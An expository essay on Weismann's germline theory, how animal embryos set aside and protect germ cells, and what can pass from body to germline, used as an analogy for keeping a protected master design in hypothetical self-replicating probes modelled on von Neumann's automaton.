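# Germline sequestration and the Weismann barrier as a model for a protected master design in self-replicating probes

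## What Weismann proposed and what a probe's blueprint would be

Early in life, many animals set apart the cells that will become eggs and sperm, a process called germline sequestration. The Weismann barrier is the principle that hereditary changes in the rest of the body do not pass into those cells. Where both hold, most of the genetic changes an animal's body acquires during its life die with it.

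Accumulating change would also be a problem for self-replicating probes, hypothetical spacecraft that would travel to another planetary system, build copies of themselves from local material, and send the copies on to do the same. Each new probe would need its own copy of the design, and a copying mistake could be passed on to every later probe in that line. One possible remedy, similar to the arrangement in animals, is for each probe to carry a protected master, a stored design used only for making copies, and to run its machinery from a separate working copy. How far the similarity goes depends on what sequestration does for animals.

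An animal grows from one fertilised egg by mitosis, the ordinary cell division in which a cell duplicates its DNA and passes a full set to each daughter cell. Eggs and sperm are gametes, the cells that fuse to begin a new individual. Germ cells are the gametes and the cells committed to producing them. The soma is the cells whose lineages end when the body dies, such as muscle, skin and nerve cells. A mutation is a change in DNA sequence, and a somatic mutation is one that arises in a body cell during the organism's life. Many mutations begin as copying errors made while a cell duplicates its DNA; others begin as damage between duplications. Selection occurs when some variants leave more descendants than others because of what they do, and so become more common at the others' expense.

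### Weismann's theory of heredity

August Weismann was a zoologist at Freiburg who turned to heredity in the 1880s. He published his full theory, *The Germ-Plasm*, in German in 1892 and in English a year later. In much of the book he argues with Charles Darwin, who had proposed a hypothesis called pangenesis. As Weismann summarised it, every cell of the body gives off minute granules, or gemmules, at each stage of its development. The gemmules multiply, travel in the blood and collect in the germ cells, and in the offspring each one grows into a cell like the one it came from. An organ altered by use or injury could then give off altered gemmules, so pangenesis allowed for the inheritance of acquired characteristics. Belief in such inheritance was common at the time, and Weismann shared it at first, as *What Is Lost in the Weismann Barrier?* (Bline, Le Goff and Allard, 2020) points out.

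Weismann kept Darwin's idea that the germ contains particles corresponding to the parts of the organism, but he rejected the release and circulation of gemmules as "wholly imaginary". He proposed instead the germ-plasm, a hereditary substance in the cell nucleus that "can never be formed anew" and only grows, multiplies and passes from one generation to the next. On this view, parents and children resemble one another because both develop from the same substance. The parent's body houses and feeds the germ cells but does not add hereditary information to them.

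He then had to explain how this substance could change as it directed the building of a body, yet appear unchanged in that body's eggs or sperm. He proposed a hierarchy of particles, which Bline and colleagues describe in detail. The smallest, the biophors, formed the structures of the cell. Groups of biophors made up determinants, each of which fixed the character of a kind of cell. Groups of determinants made up ids, which lay along the chromosomes and each contained everything necessary for a whole organism. Some cell divisions duplicated the set of determinants exactly. Others divided it unequally, so that successive cells held fewer and fewer determinants, until a mature body cell held just one. A reserve of complete, inactive germ-plasm travelled through certain lines of cells, which Weismann called germ-tracks, to the place where germ cells form.

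In Weismann's theory, inheritance runs one way largely because a cell with a single determinant cannot rebuild a germ-plasm that, he supposed, contains hundreds of thousands of them.

Weismann was wrong that hereditary material is shared out among body cells. In most animals, body cells keep all of it and differ in which genes they use. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, developed from an egg into which researchers had put the nucleus of an adult's udder cell. A few species come closer to Weismann's picture. Weismann cited Theodor Boveri's observation that early body cells of the roundworm *Ascaris* lose much of their chromatin, the material of the chromosomes. In *Transposable elements* (2016), the evolutionary biologist David Haig notes that diverse organisms eliminate large amounts of repetitive DNA from the nuclei of their body cells, which he treats as a way of silencing mobile DNA.

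The idea failed as a general rule, though, and so did Weismann's reason why a body cell could never give rise to germ cells. Bline and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers turn reprogrammed body cells into early germ-like cells. These cells still need gonad tissue around them to mature into working gametes, so the obstacle lies in a cell's development and surroundings, not in missing genes.

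### Three claims under one name

Bline and colleagues trace how later biologists mostly rejected Weismann's particles but kept his conclusion. The cell biologist Edmund Beecher Wilson replaced the germ-plasm with the germ cell. His textbook diagram, which now commonly goes under Weismann's name, shows a line of germ cells running from generation to generation while bodies branch off to the side. Geneticists replaced the germ-plasm with the genotype, which shapes the body without being shaped by it. The phrase "Weismann barrier" grew out of these revisions, and it tends to conflate claims about timing, direction and how often the germline copies itself.

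The timing claim, known as early sequestration, is that animals separate the future germ cells from all other cell lineages during embryonic development. Weismann compared how soon this happens in different animals. He thought the first division of the egg separated them in flies, though Haig puts the separation in fruit flies after the eighth round of nuclear division. Weismann counted five divisions in water fleas and ten or more in the arrow worm *Sagitta*. In hydroids, small and often colonial relatives of jellyfish, he reckoned that hundreds or even thousands of cell generations pass first, during which the ancestors of the germ cells are working parts of the body. He regarded the quick separation in flies and water fleas as a later specialisation. Haig is therefore right that Weismann's mature theory did not rest on early segregation. The theory required the germ-plasm to be continuous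 but did not require a visibly separate line of cells.

Weismann did hold the claim about direction. *Closing the circle of germline and stem cells* gives its modern form, that hereditary information can pass from germline to soma but not back. His best evidence again came from hydroids. In *Hydractinia* the future egg cells start in the outer cell layer, move into the inner one while very young, and later return to the outer layer to ripen. Weismann argued that this migration would serve no purpose if any young cell could become a germ cell, since cells already in the right place could do so. He added that animals that lose their sexual glands do not grow germ cells elsewhere, but this is not true of all organisms. *Studying Regeneration Through History as a Way of Looking Forward* reports work by the biologist B. D. Özpolat and others on organisms that regrow a germline, seemingly without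 using germ cells.

Whether such regrowth breaches the barrier depends partly on how "germline" is defined. Many biologists use the word only for cells already committed to making gametes. Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos, in *Soma as transmission control in multicellular evolution*, define it more widely, as any lineage of cells or hereditary material that can contribute to the next generation, and Haig uses "germ track" in much the same way. Planarian flatworms keep adult stem cells that can become germ cells, and on the wider definition those stem cells were germline all along. The wider definition is better for tracing inherited change, and it also applies to machines. But if every cell with descendants in the next generation counts as germline, then somatic cells have none by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Experiments can still test whether a change that arises in a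 lineage that ends with the body gets into a surviving lineage by some other route.

The claim about copying concerns copy depth, the number of successive copying steps between an original and a given copy. Every mitosis adds a step and a chance of error, so a germline that divides less often should collect fewer copying errors. This idea is reasonable, but it is not Weismann's, and the germ-tracks he described in hydroids run through hundreds or thousands of cell generations. It also does not follow from early separation or one-way flow, because an animal's germ cells can be set apart within hours and then divide for decades.

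One-way flow also allows changes that start in the germline itself. Weismann accepted that food and temperature might alter the germ-plasm directly, though he thought the effect within one generation would be imperceptibly small. In Haig's modern version, mutation, selection and chance in the germ track directly affect the genetic make-up of later generations, while the same processes in the soma do not.

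### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. He raised the question in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1948) and again in the 1949 lectures that Arthur Burks edited for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Living organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, but a machine tool is generally more complicated than the things it makes, which suggests that a machine could not do the same.

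Von Neumann's machine floats in a container among an unlimited supply of simple parts. The parts come in about a dozen kinds, including rigid girders, a muscle-like part that contracts, and parts that weld, cut, or carry signals. He ignored fuel and energy and did not ask how the parts came to exist. He admitted that this threw out half of the problem, possibly the more important half.

The machine works from a description, which is a chain of girders where a side piece stands for one and a bare joint for zero. Write φ(X) for the description of a machine X. A constructor, A, reads any such chain and builds the machine it specifies. A copier, B, duplicates any chain, whatever it specifies. A control unit, C, switches the others on and off. In the 1949 version one cycle of reproduction runs as follows:

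1. C starts B, which consumes the description and produces two copies of it.
2. C starts A, which builds the new machine from one of the copies and uses that copy up.
3. C ties the remaining copy to the new machine and cuts the pair loose.

If X is the machine A + B + C itself, the result is

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) and (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).

The parent ends up without a description. Burks notes that making a third copy would fix this. The 1948 version avoids the problem because the parent keeps the original and the offspring receives the duplicate.

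This construction isn't circular because A, B and C work for any X, so von Neumann could specify all three first and then choose A + B + C as the machine to build. He preferred copying a description, written as a chain with a beginning and an end, to inspecting the machine directly. The parts of a real machine connect in every direction, which makes it hard to keep track of what the copier has already covered.

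The copier also duplicates the chain without interpreting it, so the chain does not need to contain a description of itself. If it did, that description would need to contain another, and so on without end. Rocha's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* (2025) compares the two uses of the chain to processes in cells, which translate genes into proteins and separately duplicate the DNA without interpreting it. Von Neumann devised the scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA. He likened the description to a gene, though he thought a natural gene probably holds only general cues rather than a complete plan.

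The scheme also shows that a change must be in the description, φ, to be heritable. Suppose the machine has an additional part, D, that plays no role in reproduction. If D breaks, the parent works less well, but φ still specifies a sound D, and an intact constructor will build one into the offspring. If A, B or C breaks, the machine will usually fail to reproduce properly. If only the description of D is altered, the parent runs as before, but its offspring has a changed part, D′, and also carries the changed description, because the copier duplicates φ with the alteration included. Every later descendant inherits both. In von Neumann's account, altering the description of A, B or C leaves the next generation sterile.

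So damage to the body is not automatically inherited, but it can be. A worn copier could miscopy the description, turning a fault in the body into a change in the description. Build errors, which are faults in a manufactured part or tool, leave the description unchanged but could also be passed on. For example, a slightly misaligned constructor might keep producing constructors with the same flaw.

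### From the machine to the probe

Von Neumann described abstract automata, and later writers named the self-replicating probe after him. Such a probe would need the same basic equipment as his automata: a stored design, machinery to carry it out, and a way to copy it. It would also need things he left out, such as an energy source and ways to mine and refine the materials for its parts.

The probe's blueprint corresponds to the germline and its working machinery to the soma. Von Neumann's design has only one of the three features associated with Weismann, which is that construction runs one way, from description to body. It lacks the separation found in animals, because the same stored chain is used for both building and copying, and nothing keeps the number of copying steps low. The 1949 copier even consumes the chain it duplicates, so no original survives, and each generation's description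 has been through one more copying step than the last. A protected master would have to add the separation and keep the number of copying steps low.

Its purpose would be to prevent heritable drift, which is inherited change that accumulates along a lineage of copies, whether or not selection favours it. For example, a copying error might alter the colour specified for a probe's casing without affecting the probe's performance. The probe's descendants would inherit the new colour, and later errors would add to the change without any selection. Another error might cause a probe to skip an inspection and so reproduce faster. Its line would come to outnumber the others, and selection would then be spreading a change that faulty copying had introduced. Heritable drift differs from genetic drift, which is random change in how common a variant is in a finite population, as when a colour disappears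 because the few probes that had it happened to hit debris.

A probe that never copied from its working machinery would keep ordinary wear and damage out of its descendants' design, much as an animal does not pass somatic mutations to its young. But each offspring needs its own master, and that master is itself a copy unless every probe can go back to one original. Would copying only from a protected master stop heritable drift, or only slow it down?

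## How animal embryos set germ cells aside and keep them quiet

An animal embryo protects its germline by singling out certain cells and stopping them from turning into muscle, gut or skin. In most animals these cells are not set apart by their DNA, since body cells also keep a full set of genes. Some animals specify germ cells by maternal inheritance, in which the mother places RNA and proteins in one part of the egg and the cells that end up with enough of this material become germ cells. Others use induction, in which the egg has no such material and some cells of the embryo become germ cells in response to signals from neighbouring cells.

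The localised material in the egg is called germ plasm. Unlike Weismann's germ-plasm, it lies in the cytoplasm rather than the nucleus, and it affects what a cell becomes without altering its genes.

### Germ cells from material in the egg

In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, germ plasm forms while the egg is still in the ovary. A protein called Oskar collects at the rear of the egg, and other proteins and RNAs gather around it in granules. After fertilisation the nuclei divide repeatedly without forming separate cells, so the early embryo is one large cell with many nuclei. A few nuclei reach the germ plasm ahead of the rest. *Antagonism between germ cell-less and Torso receptor regulates transcriptional quiescence* describes how structures attached to these nuclei release the granules from the egg's outer layer and cause cells to start forming around the nuclei. These cells, called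 pole cells, are the first to form in the embryo. The other nuclei keep dividing and do not form cells until the fourteenth cycle. When the gut folds inward, it carries the pole cells with it. They then pass through the gut wall to the tissue that will become the ovary or testis.

*The dynamic evolution of panarthropod germ cell specification mechanisms* (Kao, Rivard and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments behind this account. Ultraviolet light aimed at the rear of fly eggs destroyed the germ plasm and left the flies sterile. Cytoplasm from the rear of a healthy embryo restored their fertility, but cytoplasm from the front did not. When researchers injected rear cytoplasm into the front of another embryo, pole cells formed there. Those cells produced working germ cells when moved to the rear of a third, sterile embryo. Cytoplasm from eggs still in the ovary had the same effect, so the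 mother supplies the necessary material before fertilisation. Researchers later tracked individual pole cells and found that they give rise only to germ cells. Pole cells that get lost on the way to the gonad die.

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* separates its germline through a series of unequal divisions. The fertilised egg, P0, divides into P1 and a sister cell that forms only body tissue. P1 then divides into P2 and another body cell, and the pattern repeats until P4 forms, when the embryo has about two dozen cells. P4 produces all of the worm's germ cells and nothing else, so it is the first cell committed to the germline. P0 to P3 also have descendants in the body.

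Granules in the worm's cytoplasm, called P granules, move to the rear of the fertilised egg and pass down the P line at each division. This resembles the arrangement in flies, but *Primordial Germ Cell Specification in Vertebrate Embryos* (Hansen and Pelegri, 2021) reports that worms whose P granules end up in the wrong cells can still become fertile adults. When researchers reduced four of the proteins that help assemble the granules, some germ cells took on features of body cells. The granules therefore seem to matter less for choosing the worm's germ cells than for keeping them as germ cells.

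### Germ cells from signals

A mouse egg has no localised germ plasm. Six days after fertilisation, the cells that will form the mouse's body make up a layer called the epiblast, which lies against tissue that will help form the placenta. Hansen and Pelegri's account of what happens next runs as follows:

1. At about day 6.25, the neighbouring tissue releases a signalling protein, BMP4, while cells at the rear of the embryo produce another, WNT3.
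2. In a few epiblast cells, the two signals switch on the genes for BLIMP1, PRDM14 and TFAP2C, which are proteins that control the activity of other genes.
3. These proteins switch on germline genes such as *Nanos3* and switch off genes for building the body, including the Hox genes, which lay out its parts from head to tail.
4. By day 7.5 the embryo has 30 to 40 germ cells.

A cell's position largely determines whether it responds to BMP4. Epiblast cells at the far end from the BMP4 source normally form tissues such as skin and nerve, but they became germ cells when researchers moved them next to the source. Cells moved in the opposite direction did not become germ cells. The outcome is still not final at day 7.5, since Hansen and Pelegri note that germ cells in mice, humans and pigs do not commit irreversibly until they have migrated to the genital ridge, where the ovary or testis will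 form.

A mouse embryo has no separate germline for roughly its first six days. A mutation that arises in an epiblast cell during that time can end up in the body, in the germ cells or in both.

### Which route is older

Judging by a 2003 survey of published evidence on 28 animal phyla, the major groups such as molluscs and arthropods, induction is more common than maternal inheritance and is probably the ancestral method. Maternal inheritance appeared to be the rule throughout only three phyla, the roundworms, rotifers and arrow worms. In 23 phyla, at least some members had germ cells that first became visible after the basic outline of the embryo had formed, which suggests induction. The survey also found no evidence of maternal inheritance in sponges, corals, jellyfish or the other early-branching groups it covered. Many biologists had thought maternal inheritance was the usual method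 because fruit flies, roundworms, frogs and zebrafish, which laboratories study heavily, all rely on germ plasm.

Much of the evidence came from watching for when germ cells start to look different, but a cell's fate may be settled before then. Biologists thought chickens relied on induction, for example, until researchers found a way to detect Vasa, a protein typical of germ cells. Hansen and Pelegri describe how Vasa collects where the fertilised egg first divides and ends up in six to eight of the embryo's first 300 or so cells.

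*Closing the circle of germline and stem cells* raises a different objection, that components of germ plasm seem to pass from the fertilised egg into stem cells, and then into germ cells, in some flatworms, segmented worms and sea urchins that biologists had classed as using induction. These stem cells also make body tissue, so the germline is not separate, but it does not start afresh from ordinary body cells either.

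Kao and colleagues re-examined the question in arthropods and their closest relatives, velvet worms and water bears, using embryological studies from 1860 onwards. They placed each species on a family tree and calculated which route its ancestors had most likely used. The results support induction as the ancestral route for the whole group, and also for arthropods and for insects.

The new analysis also gives an 80.6 per cent probability that the common ancestor of the insects that undergo complete metamorphosis, such as beetles, wasps, moths and flies, used induction. Germ plasm would then have evolved separately in several of its descendants, with flies and wasps each coming to use the *oskar* gene to make it. Biologists, including members of the same research group, had previously proposed that germ plasm arose once, in that common ancestor. Pea aphids, which do not undergo complete metamorphosis,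 have germ plasm but no *oskar* gene.

The evidence for induction in any one species is often weak, because it is usually just a failure to find germ plasm. It is stronger for the field cricket *Gryllus bimaculatus*, whose germ cells come from the mesoderm, the embryo's middle layer, and disappear when researchers disable a gene needed to form that layer. They also depend on BMP signals and Blimp-1, as in mice. Crickets and mice may have inherited this mechanism from a common ancestor, or may have evolved it separately, since animals have few signalling systems to draw on.

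A single species can also use both routes. In the silk moth, either the mother's supply of RNA from a gene called *nanosO* or the embryo's own is enough to produce some germ cells. The embryo forms no germ cells only if both are missing. Fruit fly pole cells can form without BMP signals, but without those signals they lack the molecular components they need to work properly as germ cells. Kao and colleagues therefore treat maternal inheritance and induction as two ends of a range.

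The route may have little effect on how species evolve. Some biologists had suggested that germ plasm speeds up evolution, because changes to the signals that build the body would no longer risk disrupting the formation of germ cells. Whittle and Extavour (2016), in *Refuting the hypothesis that the acquisition of germ plasm accelerates animal evolution*, compared species that use the two routes and found no effect on the rate of protein evolution or the formation of new species.

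### Shutting down genes and pausing division

A new germ cell is surrounded by cells that are turning into body tissue, and the signals that direct them can also reach it. In flies and worms, germ cells respond to very few of these signals because they almost completely stop transcription, the copying of genes into RNA. Without RNA copies, the genes for a muscle or gut cell have no effect.

The shutdown works on RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that transcribes most genes. To make full-length RNA, the enzyme normally needs phosphate groups at particular points along its long tail. A protein complex called P-TEFb adds some of them. According to *P-TEFb, the Super Elongation Complex and Mediator Regulate a Subset of Non-paused Genes*, the fly protein Pgc keeps P-TEFb away from the chromosomes, while the worm protein PIE-1 binds to one of its components. Both Pgc and PIE-1 prevent the tail from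 having the same phosphate groups.

Pgc is only 71 amino acids long and can silence genes without the rest of the germ plasm. In *Repression of RNA Polymerase II Transcription by a Drosophila Oligopeptide*, researchers injected it into the front of fly embryos, where the nuclei go on to form body cells. Two genes that normally become active there stayed silent. One of them still switched on as usual at the rear of the embryo, far from the injection.

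Worms without PIE-1 have no germ cells. P2 develops as its sister cell normally would, and makes extra gut and throat tissue. In flies, losing Pgc harms germ cells at least partly indirectly, by leaving them short of Nanos, another protein they need. Deshpande, Spady and colleagues (2012), in *Maintaining Sufficient Nanos Is a Critical Function for Polar Granule Component*, found that many germ cells without Pgc had very little Nanos. The cells had the same kinds of defect as germ cells that lack a working *nanos* gene, and extra Nanos in the germ cells partly corrected the problem.

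Haig doubts that the main purpose of the shutdown is to keep germ cells from becoming body cells. Bone cells avoid turning into muscle without silencing nearly all their genes, so he asks why germ cells should need to. He proposes that the shutdown evolved to control transposable elements, pieces of DNA that can move or copy themselves to other places in the genome. Most need transcription to move, so they have little opportunity to do so in a silent cell. The fate of P2 in worms without PIE-1 is good evidence for the usual explanation, but it is also compatible with Haig's, since a single shutdown would have both effects. Mammals have no early shutdown of this kind. Their embryos begin transcription very early, and Haig notes that many transposable elements move at that stage.

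Germ cells in flies and worms also stop dividing for a time. Fly pole cells divide once or twice and then pause. In the worm, P4 divides once, and its two daughters do not divide again until the larva has hatched and begun to feed. In flies, Nanos helps maintain the pause by blocking production of cyclin B, a protein that cells need for mitosis. Germ cells without Nanos can start dividing too soon. During the pause, the cells do not copy their DNA and so make no copying errors, although their DNA can still be damaged. The cells later multiply in the growing gonad, so the pause only postpones most of the copying between one generation and the next.

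### Silencing mobile DNA with small RNAs

A transposable element can spread through a population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Haig shows why by writing a sequence's reproductive success as *n* × *p*, where *n* is the number of successful gametes the body produces and *p* is the average number of copies of the sequence in each gamete. A gene on one chromosome of a pair goes into half of the gametes, so *p* is ½. If a transposable element adds a copy of itself to a different chromosome, in a cell from which all the animal's gametes descend, each gamete receives one copy on average and *p* rises to 1. The element's reproductive success then increases unless the damage cuts *n* by half or more. For the animal's other genes, *n* falls by the same amount but *p* does not rise.

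A new copy made in a body cell cannot reach the gametes, so *p* stays the same, and any harm it does to the animal reduces *n*. Elements that are active in the germline and silent elsewhere therefore leave the most copies. Setting germ cells aside does not keep these elements out, because they are already in the germline's DNA.

Animals control transposable elements largely with piRNAs, short RNAs of about 24 to 31 letters that work with a family of proteins called Piwi. Many piRNAs come from stretches of the genome full of remnants of old transposable elements. The cell transcribes such a stretch into a long RNA, then cuts that RNA into short pieces, which attach to Piwi proteins. When a piRNA matches the RNA of an active element, the Piwi protein can cut that RNA. The fragments can then become new piRNAs or help make more, so the more RNA the element produces, the more piRNAs there are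 against it. Some Piwi proteins also enter the nucleus, where their piRNAs pair with RNA still emerging from a matching element. The DNA there then becomes tightly packed, which reduces transcription.

Fly mothers pass piRNAs to their offspring through the egg. Many wild fruit flies carry a transposable element called the P element, but some old laboratory strains lack it, and their eggs have no piRNAs against it. When a male with P elements mates with a female from such a strain, the elements can move freely in the offspring's germ cells, and the offspring are often sterile. If the mother has P elements, her eggs usually contain matching piRNAs and the offspring are fertile. In mice, males without certain Piwi proteins fail to silence their transposable elements and produce no sperm.

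The system needs a matching sequence, so an element new to a species can spread before the system acquires one. Haig also expects some gaps to persist, because selection for a defence weakens once the threat becomes rare.

### Resetting epigenetic marks

Epigenetic marks are chemical groups on DNA, or on the proteins that package it, that affect which genes a cell uses without changing the DNA sequence. Cells can pass some of these marks on when they divide. *Trans-generational epigenetic regulation of C. elegans primordial germ cells* describes extensive changes to the marks after egg and sperm fuse. In many species, another round of changes follows when the embryo establishes its germline. In mice, the germ cells remove most of the methyl groups, a common type of mark, from their DNA around the time they migrate to the gonads and settle there.

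Biologists think that this resetting returns the cells to a state from which a whole animal can develop, though its full purpose is uncertain. One better-understood function in mammals is to erase the marks that show which parent certain genes came from. The embryo uses only the mother's copy of some of these genes and only the father's copy of others. A female inherits one copy of each of these genes with her father's marks. Before she passes it on, her germ cells must erase those marks and add a mother's. If that fails, her young can end up with both copies of a gene active, or neither, and may grow abnormally or die.

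Worms without SPR-5, an enzyme that removes one kind of mark from DNA-packaging proteins, are fertile at first but become less fertile over many generations as the marks build up.

Even in healthy animals, resetting does not remove every mark. In mice, certain transposable elements keep many of their methyl groups, which probably helps keep them silent. Resetting also does not restore an earlier DNA sequence, so a mutation in a germ cell remains.

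### Animals that replace lost germ cells

An animal that loses its whole germline will be sterile if its body cells cannot become germ cells. In *Is the Germline Immortal and Continuous?*, MacCord and Özpolat note that experiments on fruit flies, *C. elegans* and the frog *Xenopus* are consistent with this. They argue that biologists generalised too readily from these species, because some other animals can replace lost germ cells.

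Some of those animals normally depend on germ plasm. In the small crustacean *Parhyale hawaiensis*, a single cell of the eight-cell embryo inherits the germ plasm and gives rise to all the germ cells. When researchers destroyed that cell, the embryos formed no germ cells, yet the animals produced offspring as adults. Kao and colleagues report that the replacement germ cells appear after the embryonic stage and seem to come from the mesoderm, possibly from body cells in the gonad. In the parasitic wasp *Pimpla turionellae*, damage to the egg's germ plasm leaves the embryo without pole cells, but the larva still has germ cells.

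*Regeneration in the Segmented Annelid Capitella teleta* describes experiments in which researchers removed the cell that normally founds the germline of the marine worm *Capitella teleta*. Embryos of this species generally cannot replace a lost cell, so the larva usually lacks whatever that cell would have formed. Of 89 larvae without the founder cell, only 13 per cent had germ cells, but all the juveniles had them, and all the adults with reproductive organs were fertile. The worms recovered even when researchers also removed the precursors of much of the trunk's mesoderm, the most obvious source of replacements. The new germ cells must therefore have come from cells that would ordinarily have formed other parts of the body.

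In the sea squirt *Ciona intestinalis*, the early germ cells lie in the larva's tail. When researchers cut the tail off, cells from the rest of the body replaced the lost germ cells, and the resulting adults had fertile young.

In *Capitella* and *Ciona*, a mutation in a lineage that would normally die with the body could pass to the next generation through a replacement germ cell, even if that lineage counts as germline under the wider definition. We can't tell from these experiments how often this happens in nature, where an animal may seldom lose all its germ cells and survive.

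Replacing lost germ cells keeps an animal fertile, but the animal passes on whatever changes the replacement cells have acquired. A probe that restored a damaged master from its working copy would likewise pass on any changes in that copy. The planarian *Schmidtea polychroa*, which rebuilds its germ cells from adult stem cells, provides direct evidence that animals pass on such changes. In *Mutational profile of the regenerative process and de novo genome assembly*, researchers cut away most of each worm, including the ovaries, and let a new animal grow from the tip of the tail. The regrown worms laid eggs, and the researchers sequenced the genomes of the original worms, the regrown worms and their young. The young had inherited mutations from the regrowth, in addition to those that arise in ordinary reproduction.

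## What passes from the body into germ cells

The body can also affect the next generation without replacing any germ cells. Developing eggs and sperm take in nutrients, signals and RNA from the cells around them, and viruses sometimes infect them. This material may temporarily change the activity of some genes or permanently add new DNA, and biologists have good evidence for both effects. In principle, a germ cell could also receive a copy of a mutation that arose in a body cell, but biologists lack good evidence that this happens.

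An effect on an animal's young is not always inherited. When a pregnant mouse eats a poor diet, she also exposes her embryo to it and, if the embryo is female, the cells that will become its eggs. Ganem and Sarkies (2026), in *Epimutations*, therefore reserve the word "transgenerational" for effects that reach a generation that was not directly exposed. That means at least the grandchildren, or the great-grandchildren if the exposed animal was a pregnant mammal.

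### Small RNAs in roundworms

When a *C. elegans* worm eats bacteria that make double-stranded RNA matching one of its genes, that gene shuts down, and the silencing can pass to the worm's descendants. The signal depends on two transport proteins, SID-1 and SID-2, to get from the gut to the germ cells. The germ cells then make short RNAs that pair with RNA from the matching gene and attract RNA-dependent RNA polymerase, an enzyme that uses the gene's RNA as a template for more short RNAs. This lets each generation replenish the few short RNAs it inherits through the egg or sperm, which would otherwise be diluted as the embryo grew. The gene may therefore stay silent for many generations after the worms stop eating the original RNA.

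RNA from the worm's nerve cells can have similar effects. *Mating strategies in Caenorhabditis elegans populations are determined by male developmental history* cites earlier work in which double-stranded RNA made in neurons altered the activity of germline genes across generations. The researchers also made worms produce extra MUT-16, a protein involved in making small RNAs, in all their neurons. These worms had fewer young. Descendants that lost the added gene had more young than relatives that kept it, but only from the third generation on. Experiments like these use genetically modified worms, so they are weak evidence of how often neurons affect the germline in ordinary worms.

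The best-known claim about ordinary worms concerns PA14, a strain of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* that attracts worms and then kills them. Worms that spend 24 hours on PA14 learn to avoid it. In 2019 Coleen Murphy's group at Princeton reported that four generations of their descendants also avoided it, without any exposure to it. The group traced the inherited effect to P11, a small RNA that the bacteria make. *Molecular requirements for C. elegans transgenerational epigenetic inheritance of pathogen avoidance* (Kaletsky, Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmless bacteria engineered to make P11 had the same effect without making the worms ill. The worms therefore seem to pass on a response to RNA in their food, not a memory of being sick.

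Craig Hunter's group at Harvard could not reproduce the longer-lasting effect. *Reported transgenerational responses to Pseudomonas aeruginosa in Caenorhabditis elegans are not robust* (Gainey, Shubin and Hunter, 2025) describes strong avoidance in the trained worms and modest avoidance in their young, but avoidance in the grandchildren in only one of nine tests. The group also measured the activity of *daf-7*, a gene that becomes more active in certain sensory neurons after exposure to PA14. Its activity was reliably higher in the young, but was higher in the grandchildren in only 4 of 21 experiments. The group tried different temperatures, lighting and strains of bacteria, including bacteria from Murphy's laboratory.

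Murphy's group replied that most of these tests had left out a crucial step. In the standard test, worms choose between a spot of PA14 and a spot of ordinary food, and sodium azide in each spot paralyses them on arrival. Hunter's group mostly left out the azide and chilled the plates at the end. Kaletsky and colleagues tried both methods on untrained worms. With azide, the worms preferred PA14. Without it, they had time to reach PA14, learn to avoid it and leave, so they looked like trained worms. Kaletsky and colleagues also suspect that the bacteria Hunter's group used made too little P11.

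Neither explanation is conclusive. The young of worms trained on PA14 without P11 do not avoid PA14, so Gainey and colleagues reason that their own bacteria must have made some P11. MacNeil (2025), in *Twists and turns in the story of learned avoidance*, responds that nobody knows whether a low level of P11 could affect the young but not the grandchildren. She also notes that Hunter's group did use azide in a few tests and still saw no avoidance in the grandchildren.

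A third group, at Illinois State University, has since found the effect in grandchildren. In *Independent validation of transgenerational inheritance of learned pathogen avoidance in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Akinosho, Alexander and colleagues (2025) ran four trials with azide, with an average of 62 worms per test. They analysed 38 tests of untrained worms, 38 of trained worms, 19 of the trained worms' offspring and 43 of their grandchildren. Both later generations avoided PA14 more than untrained worms did, but less than trained worms did. Inheritance by grandchildren therefore seems fairly likely under the right conditions. The group did not test later generations, so the evidence for inheritance over four generations still comes from Murphy's laboratory.

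It is also unclear how much the effect matters outside the laboratory. Gainey and colleagues argue that it must matter little in nature if small differences between laboratories can hide it. Kaletsky and colleagues think it probably does matter in the wild, because several strains of worm show it and other *Pseudomonas* species have small RNAs with the same effect.

Both groups agree that the young of trained worms avoid PA14 only if the parents have working SID-1 and SID-2. Something therefore seems to travel through the body to the germline, but Gainey and colleagues caution that it may not be a small RNA. The two proteins are known for carrying long double-stranded RNA, but there is no evidence that either carries small RNAs efficiently.

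Inherited changes in the worm's small RNAs usually fade quickly. Ganem and Sarkies describe experiments in which researchers bred separate lines of worms from very few parents in each generation, so selection had little effect. In each generation, the small RNAs matching about 100 genes changed markedly, while only about one gene acquired a DNA mutation. The typical small RNA change lasted three or four generations. These changes arose spontaneously, not in response to anything done to the worms' bodies, but they give an idea of how long the worm's copying system can maintain a change.

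### RNA in mouse sperm

Mammals lack RNA-dependent RNA polymerase, so they have no known way to renew small RNAs in each generation. But their sperm carry RNA into the egg, and some of it comes from body cells. After leaving the testis, mouse sperm mature for about a week in a coiled tube called the epididymis. Cells lining the tube release vesicles, tiny membrane-enclosed packages that pass small RNAs to the sperm. *Epididymal extracellular vesicles harbor and convey mRNA to sperm* reports that sperm mixed with these vesicles also took up messenger RNA, the longer kind that cells use as instructions for making proteins.

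Tomar, Gomez-Velazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Epigenetic inheritance of diet-induced and sperm-borne mitochondrial RNAs*, tested whether a father's diet affects sperm in the testis or in the epididymis. They fed six-week-old male mice a high-fat or low-fat diet for two weeks. Some males then mated immediately, with sperm that had been in the epididymis during the diet. Others mated to empty the epididymis, then ate normal food for four weeks before mating again, so the later matings used sperm that had been developing in the testis during the diet.

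After the immediate matings, about 30 per cent of the sons of males on the high-fat diet had trouble controlling their blood sugar, and they still did when retested eight weeks later. Sons from the delayed matings were normal. The sample was 60 sons for the immatediate matings, three from each of 20 litters, but only 10 to 15 for the delayed ones, so the evidence that the effect wears off is weaker than the evidence that it occurs.

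The high-fat diet increased certain RNAs from the sperm's mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and have their own small genome. The researchers crossed mice with different mitochondrial genomes so that they could recognise the father's version of these RNAs in two-cell embryos. The sperm appear to make the RNAs themselves. If so, the diet changes the germ cell's own activity, and this requires no RNA from the body.

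Even if RNA from the father reaches the embryo, something else may be causing the effect on his young. *Paternal Contributions to Offspring Health* lists seminal fluid and microbes as possible carriers, along with the female's judgement of the male. *Maternal modulation of paternal effects on offspring development* develops the last of these. A female may give more or less care to her young depending on the quality of her mate, so an effect that seems to come through the sperm may come from her.

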